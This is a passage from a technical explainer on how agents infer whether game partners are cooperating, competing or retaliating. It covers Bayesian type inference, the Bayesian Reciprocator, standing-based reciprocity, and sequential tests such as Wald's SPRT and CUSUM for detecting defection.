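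People's judgments differed from the model's on one scene, in which the large agent pushed the small one a single step towards the flower and then left for the tree. People judged this to be help. The model didn't classify it that way, because the small agent was about to reach the flower anyway and a helper could have saved itself the effort. People apparently counted the push as help even though it made little difference.

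### A cooperative planner and a competitive planner

Only the large agent in these animations could have a social goal. When both players can cooperate or compete, each player's best plan depends on the other's. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' agent handles this with two planners, one for cooperating and one for competing.

In the grid games, the round ends as soon as either player reaches its goal, so both can score only by arriving on the same turn. In one game, each player can head for a goal at the side or a nearer one in the middle. Both score if they both go to the sides, but if both head for the middle, they collide and only one scores.

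The *cooperative planner* imagines a single group agent that controls both players and maximises

$$U_G=w\,U_1+(1-w)\,U_2,$$

where $w$ is the weight on player 1's utility. It calculates a Q-value for each pair of actions and turns these into probabilities as before:

$$\pi^G(a_1,a_2\mid s)\propto e^{\beta Q_G(s,a_1,a_2)}.$$

A real player controls only its own moves, so it finds its part of the plan by adding up the probabilities over the other player's actions:

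$$\pi_1^G(a_1\mid s)=\sum_{a_2}\pi^G(a_1,a_2\mid s).$$

With $w=0.5$, the group agent maximises half the sum of the rewards, which gives the same best plans as maximising the sum. The earlier methods used the same standard of cooperation.

The *competitive planner* maximises one player's reward, using a simpler model of the other player to predict its moves. A level-0 player heads for its goal as if it were alone on the board. A level-1 player plays the best response to a level-0 player, a level-2 player to a level-1 player, and so on. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues used level 1 and found that higher levels gave similar results.

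The two planners give the probability of the partner's actions under each intention, which is what Bayes' rule needs:

$$P(\text{intention}\mid\text{data})\propto P(\text{data}\mid\text{intention})\,P(\text{intention}).$$

The agent can then base a simple strategy on the intentions it has inferred. For example, it can play tit-for-tat by using its cooperative planner if the partner probably cooperated in the last round and its competitive planner otherwise.

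### When is an act diagnostic?

With only two intentions, it is easiest to work with odds. Each act multiplies the odds of cooperation by the ratio of its probabilities under the two intentions:

$$\frac{P(\text{coop}\mid\text{data})}{P(\text{comp}\mid\text{data})}=\frac{P(\text{coop})}{P(\text{comp})}\times\prod_t\frac{P(a_t\mid s_t,\text{coop})}{P(a_t\mid s_t,\text{comp})}.$$

Suppose Red is playing Coins and starts with even odds that Blue is cooperative. Blue then acts three times:

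| Blue's act | Probability if cooperative | Probability if competitive | Odds of cooperation afterwards | Probability of cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves away from a red coin | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2:1 | 0.67 |
| Moves to the middle of an empty board | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2:1 | 0.67 |
| Moves towards a red coin | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1:3 | 0.25 |

An act is *diagnostic* if one type is much more likely to do it than the other. The second act doesn't change the odds because both types are equally likely to do it. Even a surprising act leaves the odds unchanged if its probability is the same under both types, such as 0.01.

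Bayesian inference over partner types has the same four parts as the other classifiers. It uses two reference policies instead of one and measures each act by the logarithm of the ratio of its probabilities under the two policies. Adding up these logarithms gives the log odds, and the threshold is a probability.

An action can reveal something about a partner's type before the partner gains anything. In the opening example, Blue stepped right from the corner, towards a red coin. A cooperative Blue would do this about half the time, because moving down was equally good, and a selfish Blue would do it almost every time. The step therefore lowers the probability that Blue is cooperative from 0.5 to about 0.33, although its debit is zero. The inference that Blue is selfish is justified but weak.

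How much an act reveals about a partner's type also depends on $\beta$. If an act is worth half a point less to a cooperator than its best action, the cooperator is 1.6 times less likely to choose it at $\beta=1$, and 7.4 times less likely at $\beta=4$, the value Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues used. An agent that sets $\beta$ too high will infer too much from a clumsy cooperator's mistakes, and one that sets it too low will be slow to learn any partner's type.

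How much an outcome reveals about players' intentions also depends on the structure of the game. Some of Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' games are coordination games, in which competitive players can also both reach their goals, perhaps by luck, so this outcome reveals little. In a social dilemma, the same outcome is strong evidence of cooperation because competitive players would very rarely produce it.

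### Learning who should give way

In the game where one player has to walk around the other, a group agent with $w=0.5$ is indifferent to who makes the detour. The players may therefore choose incompatible plans, each waiting for the other to go around. If $w$ favours player 1, the group agent sends player 2 on the detour, so the players no longer wait for each other.

The players can't discuss $w$, so each infers it from the history $H$ of their interaction:

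$$P(w\mid H)\propto P(H\mid w)\,P(w).$$

To calculate $P(H\mid w)$, the agent runs the cooperative planner with each candidate weight and checks how well the planner predicts what both players did. The agents start at $w=0.5$ and update after each round. If player 1 took the detour in the last round, weights that favour player 2 explain this best, so player 1 becomes more likely to take the detour again. Because the weight is an input to the planner, the players can carry this convention over to a new layout.

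The agent uses a different mechanism to choose between plans that are equally good for both players, such as both circling clockwise or both circling anticlockwise. It adds a bonus to the Q-values of joint actions the pair has used before. The resulting convention is tied to particular positions and doesn't carry over to other layouts.

When a partner goes straight instead of making the detour, amTFT can mistake this for defection. Inferring $w$ also avoids this error, because the agent can conclude that the partner is following a cooperative plan with different weights.

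The disadvantage is that this approach rewards stubbornness. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues expect patient players who insist on the advantage to get a larger share, much as a stubborn partner could exploit Stastny and colleagues' more flexible version of amTFT. In the extreme case, all the weight is on the partner, so the "group" plan is to get the partner as many points as possible, and a selfish partner's behavior would fit that plan very well. An agent that infers $w$ therefore needs a prior or a limit that stops it from treating such weights as cooperation.

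### Tests with people

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues recruited people online and had about 50 pairs play each of four games, two coordination games and two social dilemmas. Each pair played 30 rounds of one game without knowing how many there would be, and earned bonuses for points. The researchers counted a round as cooperative if both players reached a goal. Before each round, the model inferred the players' intentions and conventions from the rounds so far and predicted whether the pair would cooperate.

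The researchers then compared each pair's predicted and actual rates of cooperation. They did the same with two cut-down models that had only one planner each. The correlations were:

| Game | Both planners | Competitive planner only | Cooperative planner only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination game 1 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Coordination game 2 | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.91 |
| Social dilemma 1 (one player must walk around the other) | 0.96 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
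| Social dilemma 2 | 0.97 | −0.09 | −0.03 |

In the dilemmas, some pairs settled into cooperation and others rarely cooperated, and a model with one planner couldn't account for both. The results are good evidence that people switch between something like these two modes. They are weaker evidence that people use Bayes' rule to decide when to switch. The model is given all of a pair's earlier rounds, so it can easily predict pairs that always or never cooperate. A rule that predicts each pair will repeat its last round might also do well, but the paper doesn't test one.

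Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Computational Foundations of Human Social Intelligence*, tested the inference more directly by asking people to rate how cooperative each player was after every move. In a game with goals in the middle and at the sides, people judged both players cooperative after each had taken just one step outwards. A player that stepped towards the middle seemed slightly competitive, but if it then waited so that both could score together, people rated it as cooperative as its partner. Even after the players had collided in the middle, a player could reverse people's judgement of it by waiting.

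The model's ratings had a correlation of 0.9 with people's across this game and a second one based on a four-way road junction. In the junction game, it rated players too highly when both waited at first and then both moved and collided. Kleiman-Weiner suggests that the model may have given too much weight to the earlier waiting.

People also seem to remember a partner's intention separately from the moves that revealed it. Kleiman-Weiner's *Précis for "Computational Foundations of Human Social Intelligence"* reports that anonymous pairs kept reciprocating when the game changed after every interaction. Copying the partner's last move would be useless then, because the same move can mean something different in the next game.

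### Groups and alliances

With three or more players, an agent has to work out who is cooperating with whom. Shum, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2019), in *Theory of Minds*, describe each possible set of alliances with a structure they call a *composable team hierarchy*. They build these structures from three operations:

- *Joint planning* treats several players as one agent that maximises their combined reward.
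- *Best response* finds the best policy for a single player.
- *Replacement* fixes the policies of some players and treats those players as part of the environment, which leaves a smaller game for the others.

Suppose A believes that B and C have teamed up against it. The algorithm first replaces A with a simple policy that ignores the other players, and plans jointly for B and C. It then replaces B and C with that joint plan and finds A's best response. Applying these steps in other orders produces other alliances, including one in which A expects C to betray the group. Bayes' rule is then used to compare the resulting hierarchies by how well they predict each player's moves.

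Shum and colleagues tested this in a stag hunt with three hunters, two stags and two hares. A hunter can catch a hare alone for 1 point. Stags run away, and at least two hunters have to enter a stag's square together to catch it. Each stag is worth 20 points, shared between the hunters who catch it. Thirty-seven people watched nine short scenes and rated how likely each pair of hunters was to be cooperating.

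The algorithm's ratings followed people's closely, including their changes of mind. In one scene, two hunters seemed to be cornering a stag until one turned aside for a hare, and both people and the algorithm quickly stopped rating them as a team. The algorithm generally gave more confident ratings than people did. In another scene, it was slower than people to identify a pair as a team, and giving cooperative hypotheses a higher prior brought its ratings closer to theirs. This suggests people start by expecting some cooperation.

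In a second experiment, people predicted each hunter's next move. The algorithm's predictions correlated with theirs at above 0.7 and were closer to them than the predictions of a model without joint planning. However, hunters who work together on a stag have to move towards the same place, so a simple rule based on whether hunters are converging might also do well in these scenes. Shum and colleagues propose scenes with doors and buttons as a harder test.

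The algorithm matched people's ratings of the teams better when it averaged over all the hypotheses than when it used only the most likely one. Keeping several hypotheses also helps an agent decide what to do. In *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations* (2026), a robot approaching a junction infers what another vehicle intends. In both scenarios, planning with the probability distribution was safer than planning with only the most probable intention. An agent that keeps only its best guess ignores a 10% chance that the other driver won't yield, even though that chance is a good reason to slow down.

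### The cost of planning for every hypothesis

Each hypothesis needs its own plan, which takes little computation with two players, two types and a small board. Coins has about 30,000 arrangements of players and coin, so a computer can calculate each type's policy in advance. During play, each update takes one multiplication per type. The cooperative and selfish policies that amTFT learns through self-play could also supply the probabilities, provided that the networks give similar probabilities to equally good actions. If a network chose one of two equally good moves 99.9% of the time, the update would treat the other move much as Grim does.

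The computation required rises steeply with the number of players. If each has five actions, three players have 125 joint actions and ten have almost 10 million. There are five ways to divide three players into teams, 52 ways to divide five, and 115,975 ways to divide ten. Shum and colleagues acknowledge that their method scales poorly. They suggest using visible signs of group membership, such as clothing or language, to rule out hypotheses, but warn that this could introduce bias.

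Realistic movement is expensive even with two agents. Netanyahu, Shu and colleagues (2021), in *PHASE*, created 500 animations of agents that push objects around, have limited vision and may be friendly, hostile or neutral to each other. An agent can have any of 14 physical goals or try to help or hinder the other, and it has one of four levels of strength. That allows about 4,000 combinations for a pair, and testing just one means simulating the whole scene. Their method reduces the work as follows:

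1. It guesses 15 combinations from simple visual cues, such as which object an agent ended up near.
2. It simulates each combination and compares the simulated movements with the real ones.
3. It picks a stretch of the animation, favouring those where the simulation fits badly, and uses it to propose a new combination.
4. It keeps or rejects the proposal according to how well it explains the whole animation, and repeats the process six times.

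This takes roughly a hundred simulations instead of thousands. The method identified the relationship correctly in 88% of the test animations, compared with 99% for people and 77% and 61% for two neural networks that didn't plan. But it had the advantage of using the same planner that had generated the animations, so the true explanation was always among its hypotheses. An agent that meets an unfamiliar partner can't assume this.

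### When the true type is missing

Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the types on the list, even if none of them fits. For example, Baker and colleagues' simplest model assumed that the dot had one fixed goal, so it could explain a detour only as random error, and it fitted people's ratings best with a low $\beta$. In a second experiment, people saw a whole path and judged what the dot's goal had been at an earlier point. The fixed-goal model had a correlation of 0.57 with their answers, compared with 0.95 for a model that let the goal change along the way.

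A partner's type can also change. Suppose Blue performs ten acts that are each twice as likely from a cooperator as from a selfish partner, which moves Red's odds that Blue is a cooperator from even to 1,024:1. If Blue then becomes selfish and each act favours selfishness by 2:1, Red needs ten more acts to get back to even odds. If Red instead allows a 5% chance of a change of type at each step, the odds never rise much above 19:1, and three selfish acts bring them below even. The drawback is that Red can never be very sure of a partner whose type stays constant.

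Other missing types are harder to anticipate. Suppose Blue is spiteful or broken and does something that a cooperator would do with a probability of 0.02 and a selfish player with a probability of 0.04. If Red starts with even odds, then after three such acts the odds are 8:1 in favour of selfishness. Red is now 89% sure that Blue is selfish, even though a selfish player would be very unlikely to act this way. Red can protect itself by adding a third type that picks among five actions at random, giving each a probability of 0.2. If all three types start out equally likely, the random type has a probability of 99% after the same three acts. Red still doesn't know what Blue wants, but it knows that neither of the original types explains Blue's behaviour.

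An agent can also consider a continuous range of types. The player in *Bayesian tit-for-tat fosters cooperation in evolutionary stochastic games* (2025) assumes that, in each of two game states, its partner has one fixed probability of cooperating after cooperation and another after defection. It updates its beliefs about all four. This covers infinitely many strategies, but none that depend on anything before the last round.

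Kleiman-Weiner's thesis goes further with a method that considers strategies of any complexity. It represents each strategy as a machine with any number of internal states, which moves between them depending on what the other player does. In data from people playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the method found that simple strategies such as always defecting described most players well. For one pair that played 23 rounds, it found some evidence for tit-for-tat but more for larger machines that nobody had listed in advance.

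Both methods take labelled moves as input. In a Markov game, an agent would first have to infer whether its partner cooperated in each round, then look for a strategy behind those inferences. The second step matters because the 2016 model's two intentions don't cover a partner that is also judging the agent, as the Bayesian Reciprocator does in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (2025). Such a partner may act competitively only because it has concluded that the agent is competing.

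## How can retaliation be told apart from selfishness?

When Blue takes a red coin, it may be acting selfishly or retaliating for something it saw as defection. To tell which, Red has to consider what Blue believed at the time. If Blue has only ever seen Red leave blue coins alone, it has nothing to retaliate for, so the theft suggests selfishness or an accident.

An agent that infers its partner's goals but ignores its partner's beliefs can mistake retaliation for selfishness. Qi and Vul (2020), in *Adaptive Behavior in Variable Games Requires Theory of Mind*, had agents play 100 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma whose payoffs changed every round. One agent used Bayes' rule to estimate how much its partner cared about the agent's payoff, assuming that the partner expected it to choose at random. This agent was selfish and usually defected, so a tit-for-tat partner defected in return, and the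 agent concluded that the partner was selfish too.

### Beliefs about beliefs

To recognise retaliation, Red has to estimate what Blue believes about Red. If Blue reasons the same way, its belief about Red depends on what it thinks Red believes about Blue, and so on without end.

*A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005) builds such beliefs in levels. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the physical state of the world, and each higher level adds beliefs about an agent one level below. No computer could run an agent with infinitely many levels, so the framework stops at a fixed level. Each agent then assumes its partner reasons less deeply than it does, which is wrong whenever two agents of the same level meet.

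Even a few levels of nested beliefs take a lot of computation. In a group of ten, each player has to model nine others, each of whom models nine others, and so on, so there are 729 chains of beliefs at the third level. The beliefs are also hard to write down. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) proves that, without restrictions, a belief nested two or more levels deep can't assign a probability to every possible belief at the level below.

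### The Bayesian Reciprocator

Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós, Rand and Tenenbaum avoid this regress in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*. Their agent, the Bayesian Reciprocator, cares about its partner's payoff to the extent that it believes its partner is the same type of agent. With two players, its utility is

$$U_i=R_i+B_{ij}R_j,$$

where $R_i$ and $R_j$ are the players' payoffs and $B_{ij}$ is player $i$'s belief, between 0 and 1, that player $j$ has this same utility function. When the belief is 1, the agent values both payoffs equally, and when it is 0, the agent is selfish. In terms of social value orientation, the tangent of the agent's angle is $B_{ij}$, so the angle moves between 0° and 45° as the agent learns about its partner.

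The agent updates its belief in each possible utility function $U$ after seeing its partner take action $a_j^t$ in game $G^t$:

$$B_{ij}^{t}(U)\propto P(a_j^t\mid U,G^t,B_{ji}^{t})\,B_{ij}^{t-1}(U).$$

This is Bayes' rule with one addition, $B_{ji}$, the partner's belief about the agent. Selfish and altruistic partners ignore this belief when they choose an action. A reciprocator uses it to decide how much weight to give the agent's payoff.

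The agent can't observe $B_{ji}$, so it uses $B_{i\cap j}$ instead, the belief that an outsider would form after watching only the events that both players saw. This leaves out anything the agent alone knows, such as whether its own last act was an accident. The partner can do the same calculation and get the same answer, so the agent doesn't need to work out further levels of beliefs about beliefs.

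This also saves memory. Each agent stores one set of shared beliefs per partner if all interactions are private, and only one set in total if everyone sees everything. In the worst case, every possible combination of players has seen something together, which means about 1,000 sets for ten players.

The substitution works only if the agent has also seen the evidence its partner is acting on. If Alice secretly watches Bob cheat someone else and then refuses to help him, Bob will mistake her refusal for selfishness. This problem hardly arises in the simulations, where either everyone sees an act or only the players involved do.

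### A worked example

Suppose Alice and Bob take turns choosing whether to give, which takes 1 point from the player and earns the other player 3, or keep, which changes nothing. If a reciprocator believes with probability $B$ that its partner is also a reciprocator, giving is worth $3B-1$ to it, so it gives when $B$ is above 1/3.

Bob initially assigns a probability of 0.5 to Alice being a reciprocator, 0.25 to her being selfish and 0.25 to her being an altruist who always values both payoffs equally. Alice has the same initial beliefs about Bob. Players do what they intend 95% of the time.

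If Alice moves first, a reciprocator in her position would intend to give, because 0.5 is above 1/3. If she keeps, Bob multiplies each type's prior by the probability that this type would keep:

- Reciprocator: 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025
- Selfish: 0.25 × 0.95 = 0.2375
- Altruist: 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.0125

Dividing the first number by the sum of all three gives a belief of about 0.09 that Alice is a reciprocator.

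Now suppose Bob moved first and kept. Both players saw this, so Bob can work out that Alice's belief in him has fallen to 0.09. A reciprocator in her position would intend to keep. If Alice does keep, the first number becomes 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475, the other two stay the same, and Bob's belief that she is a reciprocator rises to about 0.66.

| What Bob sees | Reciprocator | Selfish | Altruist |
|---|---|---|---|
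| Nothing yet | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Alice keeps, unprovoked | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.05 |
| Alice keeps after Bob kept | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| Alice gives, unprovoked | 0.66 | 0.02 | 0.33 |
| Alice gives after Bob kept | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.86 |

Alice's retaliation doesn't help Bob tell whether she is a reciprocator or selfish. Both types would have kept, so the odds between them stay at 2:1. His belief that she is a reciprocator rises only because an altruist would probably have given.

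In the last row, Alice gives to someone who has just kept, which convinces Bob that she is an altruist rather than a reciprocator. His belief that she is his own type falls to 0.09, so he keeps on his next turn. A Bayesian Reciprocator therefore exploits partners that it recognises as unconditional cooperators.

### Why misperception does more damage than accidents

Suppose Bob is a reciprocator and his first keep was an accident. Alice keeps in return. Bob's belief in her is now 0.66, so he gives on his next turn. A selfish player would be unlikely to do this, so Alice's belief in Bob rises from 0.09 back to exactly 0.5, and she gives too. The accident has led to only one retaliation. If Bob had ignored Alice's beliefs and treated her retaliation as unprovoked, his belief in her would have been 0.09. He would have kept again, and the feud would have continued.

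Accidents matter even less once the players have some history. If Alice gives once and later keeps without provocation, Bob's belief in her falls only to 0.5, so he does not retaliate. He would have retaliated if she had done the same on her first turn.

Now suppose that nobody has an accident, but Bob misperceives Alice's first act. She gives, and he thinks she kept:

1. Bob's belief in Alice falls to 0.09, so he keeps. He assumes that she will understand why.
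2. Alice knows that she gave, so Bob's keep looks unprovoked to her. Her belief in him falls to 0.09, and she keeps in return.
3. Bob thinks his own keep was justified, so he expects a reciprocator to give. When Alice keeps instead, his belief in her falls to about 0.005, and he keeps again.
4. Alice thinks her own keep was justified too, so her belief in Bob also falls to about 0.005.

From here on, neither player will give except by accident. When Bob kept by accident, both players knew that he had started the trouble, so Alice could retaliate without losing his trust, and he could repair the damage by giving. After a misperception, each player blames the other and, assuming that both saw the same events, expects the other to accept the blame.

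### Results in simulated populations

Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues tested the agent in populations of ten that could contain Bayesian Reciprocators, selfish players and altruists. In each game, one player could do nothing or choose from a list of options with randomly generated costs and benefits. No two games were the same and no option had a label, so a strategy like tit-for-tat couldn't be used.

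After each generation of games, one player copied the type of another, usually one with a high total payoff, or occasionally switched to a random type. The researchers calculated how common each type would be in the long run:

| Setting | What varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Same pair plays repeatedly, in private | Number of games per pair | Reciprocators most common from three games upward |
| Same pair plays nine games, in private | Rate of action errors | Reciprocators beat selfish players below 0.3 |
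| Each pair meets at most once, others may watch | Rate of action errors | Cooperation can survive above 0.2 if enough acts are public |
| Each pair meets at most once, everyone watches | Rate of observation errors | Selfish players win from 0.075 upward |

Reciprocators need several games because they start by trusting a stranger and lose points if the stranger is selfish. They usually identified selfish partners within a few games. They took longer to tell altruists from other reciprocators, since both begin by cooperating, but they learned faster when they could watch an altruist give to a player that everyone knew was selfish.

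The limits of 0.3 and 0.075 come from different settings, so comparing them exaggerates the difference between the two kinds of error. The last two rows are a fairer comparison because each pair meets at most once in both, and there the agent still tolerated well over twice as many action errors as observation errors. One reason may be that several players observe each act. If each of the nine other players independently misperceives 7.5% of acts, all nine see an act correctly only about half the time.

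The Bayesian Reciprocator also played the repeated prisoner's dilemma against strategies including tit-for-tat, a more generous version of it, and *win-stay, lose-shift*, which cooperates only if both players made the same move in the last round. The cooperative strategies broke down when more than 10% of moves were accidents, while the Bayesian Reciprocator still came out ahead when 20–30% were. It has an advantage over rules that look only at the last round because it weighs a defection against everything it has seen before.

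### Standing

An older way to recognise retaliation, which doesn't use probabilities, is to give each player a *standing*, either good or bad. The economist Robert Sugden proposed this in 1986, and Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997) give the rules in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*. A player who cooperates is always in good standing afterwards. A player in good standing who defects against a partner in bad standing stays in good standing. Any other defection leaves the player in bad standing.

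Contrite tit-for-tat defects only when it is in good standing and its partner isn't. If one of two such players defects by accident, it loses its good standing and cooperates in the next round. Its partner defects in that round but keeps its good standing, and then both cooperate again. Alice and Bob recovered from Bob's accident in the same way, but contrite tit-for-tat needs only two labels, "in good standing" and "not in good standing".

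A record of recent moves, however long, can't replace standing. When two players take turns defecting, only the one who defected first is in bad standing, and a record of the last ten rounds doesn't show who that was if the feud began earlier.

Standing is also vulnerable to misperception. Boerlijst and colleagues show that if one contrite player wrongly believes the other has defected, the two begin to take turns defecting, each believing it is in the right. With Axelrod's payoffs, they average 2.5 points per round instead of the 3 from mutual cooperation.

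When both players use win-stay, lose-shift, they return to cooperation after one of them defects by accident or because it misperceived a move. The players made different moves in that round, so both defect in the next. They have then made the same move, so both cooperate again. However, the strategy also cooperates every other round with a partner that always defects. An agent that uses it can therefore end a feud without telling retaliation from selfishness, but has less protection against selfish partners.

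### Justified defection in groups

Standing also applies when players judge how others treat third parties. A simpler rule called *image scoring* lowers a player's reputation for refusing to help anyone, even a known cheat. *A tale of two defectors* (Panchanathan and Boyd, 2003) found that image scoring can't sustain cooperation when players make errors, while standing can. But standing requires more information, because an observer has to know the reputation of the player who was refused.

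Observers also have to agree about reputations. If Carol thinks Bob is a cheat and Dave doesn't, Alice's refusal to help Bob looks justified to Carol and selfish to Dave, so they now disagree about Alice as well. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* (2021) describes how such disagreements spread when people judge privately. Grading reputations on a finer scale than just good or bad can help, according to *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* (2023).

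People seem to judge justified defection as neutral, whereas the standing rules judge it as good. *Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity* (Yamamoto, Suzuki and Umetani, 2020) reports three experiments with 200 people each. In one, a restaurant worker asks a colleague to take over a night shift, and participants rate the colleague on a scale from 3 to 15. The median rating was 6 when the colleague refused a helpful worker and 9, the middle of the scale, when the colleague refused one who often shirked. Most ratings of the justified refusal were near the middle, so the median doesn't come from a mixture of people who approved and people who disapproved. The other two experiments had the same median for justified refusals.

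A neutral rating makes sense because, as in the worked example, a reciprocator and a selfish person would both refuse to help a shirker, so the refusal doesn't show which of them the colleague is. *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity* (Sasaki, Okada and Nakai, 2017) proposes a similar norm called "Staying", under which a person's reputation doesn't depend on how they treat someone with a bad reputation. People respond to unconditional kindness differently from the Bayesian Reciprocator. They gave helping the shirker a median rating of 12, almost as high as helping the good worker, whereas the Bayesian Reciprocator would stop giving weight to the helper's payoff.

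### What the Bayesian Reciprocator must know

The agent needs a list of possible partner types. In the simulations, its prior assigned a probability of 0.5 to the partner being its own type and divided the rest among the other types in the tournament, so every partner it met was on the list. The results were similar when the researchers replaced 0.5 with other values, but they didn't test partners missing from the list.

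The selfish players in the simulations were also easy to detect, because they maximised their payoff in the current game without planning ahead. *Neural Amortized Inference for Nested Multi-agent Reasoning* (2023) describes planners that simulate how their own actions will change a partner's beliefs. A selfish player with such a planner could give to its partner in every round except the last, and the Bayesian Reciprocator would classify it as a reciprocator or an altruist until then. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues argue that nobody can fake the agent's behaviour without adopting it, but a partner can fake it by behaving this way only while it benefits from doing so.

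Some genuine cooperators don't count as the agent's own type either. If a Bayesian Reciprocator became certain that its partner was playing tit-for-tat, it would give no weight to the partner's payoff and defect. It can cooperate with a tit-for-tat player only while it thinks the partner might be another Bayesian Reciprocator.

Finally, both players have to know each other's payoffs. Suppose Alice loses 2 points by giving, but Bob thinks she loses only 1. A reciprocator whose belief in Bob is 0.5 would give up at most 1.5 points for him to gain 3, so Alice keeps. Bob expected a reciprocator to give, so his belief in her falls to 0.09 and he retaliates. Alice thinks he knows how much she loses by giving, so she sees his retaliation as unprovoked.

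## How much evidence is enough?

The methods so far turn a partner's behaviour into a number, such as a running total of gains or a probability. The agent still has to decide when that number is high enough to stop cooperating. Stopping too soon punishes cooperators, while waiting too long lets a defector keep profiting. Statisticians study this problem as *sequential testing*, in which evidence arrives one piece at a time and the tester can stop at any point.

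### Wald's test

Abraham Wald developed the *sequential probability ratio test* in the 1940s for checking the quality of manufactured goods. Applied to a partner, it scores each act by how much more likely a defector is to do it than a cooperator:

$$z_t=\log\frac{P(a_t\mid s_t,\text{defector})}{P(a_t\mid s_t,\text{cooperator})}.$$

The agent adds up these scores. It classes the partner as a defector if the total $S_t$ reaches an upper threshold, classes it as a cooperator if the total reaches a lower one, and otherwise keeps watching. For a false alarm rate of $\alpha$ and a missed defection rate of $\beta$, the thresholds are approximately

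$$\log\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}\quad\text{and}\quad\log\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}.$$

With both error rates at 5%, the thresholds for the log-likelihood ratio are 2.94 and −2.94. An act that is twice as likely from a defector adds 0.69, so five such acts in a row, starting from zero, are enough to judge the partner a defector.

Adding this total to the logarithm of the prior odds gives the same result as the Bayesian update described earlier:

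$$\log\frac{P(\text{defector}\mid\text{data})}{P(\text{cooperator}\mid\text{data})}=\log\frac{P(\text{defector})}{P(\text{cooperator})}+S_t.$$

If the agent starts with even odds, a total of 2.94 means odds of 19:1, or a 95% probability that the partner is a defector. If it starts by believing that nine partners in ten cooperate, it needs a total of 5.14 to be equally sure, which takes eight of those acts instead of five.

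Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average than Wald's. For example, if a cooperator's acts average 0 on some measure and a defector's average 1, with a standard deviation of 1 for both, a fixed-length test needs 11 observations for 5% error rates, while Wald's needs about six on average.

### Page's cumulative sum

Wald's test assumes that the partner's type never changes. If it does change, credit from earlier cooperation delays detection.

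The *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, solves this by looking for a change instead of a fixed type. Wang and Xie (2022), in *Sequential change-point detection*, explain how it works. The agent considers every step at which the partner might have started defecting, adds up the evidence since that step, and takes the largest of these sums. It can do this without storing the history, because the result obeys a simple rule:

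$$C_t=\max(0,\;C_{t-1}+z_t).$$

$C_t$ has a floor at zero because the partner may not have started defecting yet. When $C_t$ passes a threshold, the agent concludes that the partner has changed.

A Bayesian version, the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, adds the likelihood ratios for all possible starting points instead of taking the largest. This corresponds to assuming that a cooperator has a very small, constant chance of becoming a defector at each step.

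Wang and Xie point out that CUSUM works well only if the scores average less than zero before the change and more than zero after it. Log-likelihood ratios always meet this condition when the two models are correct, but scores based on rewards may not.

### Three running totals

Three idealised cases show how much this matters. In the second and third, a cooperator's scores are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A defector's score at each step is 1 higher on average.

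1. *A plain total with a small bias.* As in the earlier debit example, overestimating each score by 0.05 takes a cooperator's total to 5, the threshold here, after about 100 steps.
2. *A floor at zero.* The estimates are unbiased and the threshold is 10. A random walk typically moves about $\sqrt{t}$ from its starting point in $t$ steps, and the floor stops it from drifting downwards, so a cooperator reaches the threshold after roughly 10² = 100 steps.
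3. *A floor and an allowance.* The agent also subtracts 0.5 from every score. A cooperator's total now tends to fall, and a false alarm requires a long run of bad luck.

Sandeep and Mukhopadhyay (2024), in *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of CUSUM Chart*, give a formula by David Siegmund for the average time to a false alarm in the third case. With an allowance of $K$, it is

$$\frac{e^{2Kb}-2Kb-1}{2K^2}.$$

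The simplest version treats the total as a continuous random path (a Brownian motion) and sets $b$ equal to the threshold $H$. With $K=0.5$ and $H=10$, this gives about 44,000 steps. A real total moves in jumps and usually overshoots the threshold. Siegmund's correction accounts for this by setting $b=H+1.166$, which raises the figure to about 141,000 steps.

| Running total | Steps to a false alarm | Steps to detect a defector |
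|---|---|---|
| Plain total, bias of 0.05, threshold 5 | about 100 | about 5 |
| Floor at zero, threshold 10 | roughly 100 | about 10 |
| Floor at zero, allowance of 0.5, threshold 10 | roughly 44,000 | about 20 |

The allowance makes false alarms hundreds of times rarer but only doubles the time it takes to detect a defector, because a defector still adds 0.5 per step after the subtraction. Raising the threshold instead would be a poor substitute. The agent would need a threshold of about 210 to go 44,000 steps between false alarms, and a defector could then go undetected for 210 steps.

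The allowance of 0.5 also has a statistical justification. For normally distributed scores whose mean rises from 0 to 1, the log-likelihood ratio is the score minus 0.5, so the third case is exactly Page's test. More generally, Bourazas (2026) explains in *Statistical Process Control* that the best allowance is half the change the tester wants to detect.

The 44,000 steps depend heavily on the noise. If the standard deviation is 2 instead of 1, the same formula, rescaled, gives about 70 steps. An agent that estimates scores by simulation may therefore gain more from extra simulations than from adjusting its threshold. Bias matters less here than in a plain total. Overestimating every score by 0.05 cuts the 44,000 steps to about 20,000.

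### The totals that the detectors keep

The amTFT agent's debit total is a plain sum, as in the first case. Lerer and Peysakhovich limit the build-up of errors by recording a debit of zero whenever the partner takes the prescribed action, so only actions that differ from the prescribed one add noise or bias.

Reciprocal Q-augmentation uses a cumulative sum with a floor but no allowance. If the partner behaves exactly as the agent's own cooperative policy would, the increments average zero, as in the second case. Morri and colleagues could make false alarms much rarer by subtracting a small allowance at each step. Peysakhovich and Lerer already do something similar in their simulated reward thresholds. They mix in a share of the defector's expected rewards, which gives the partner more leeway as the game goes on.

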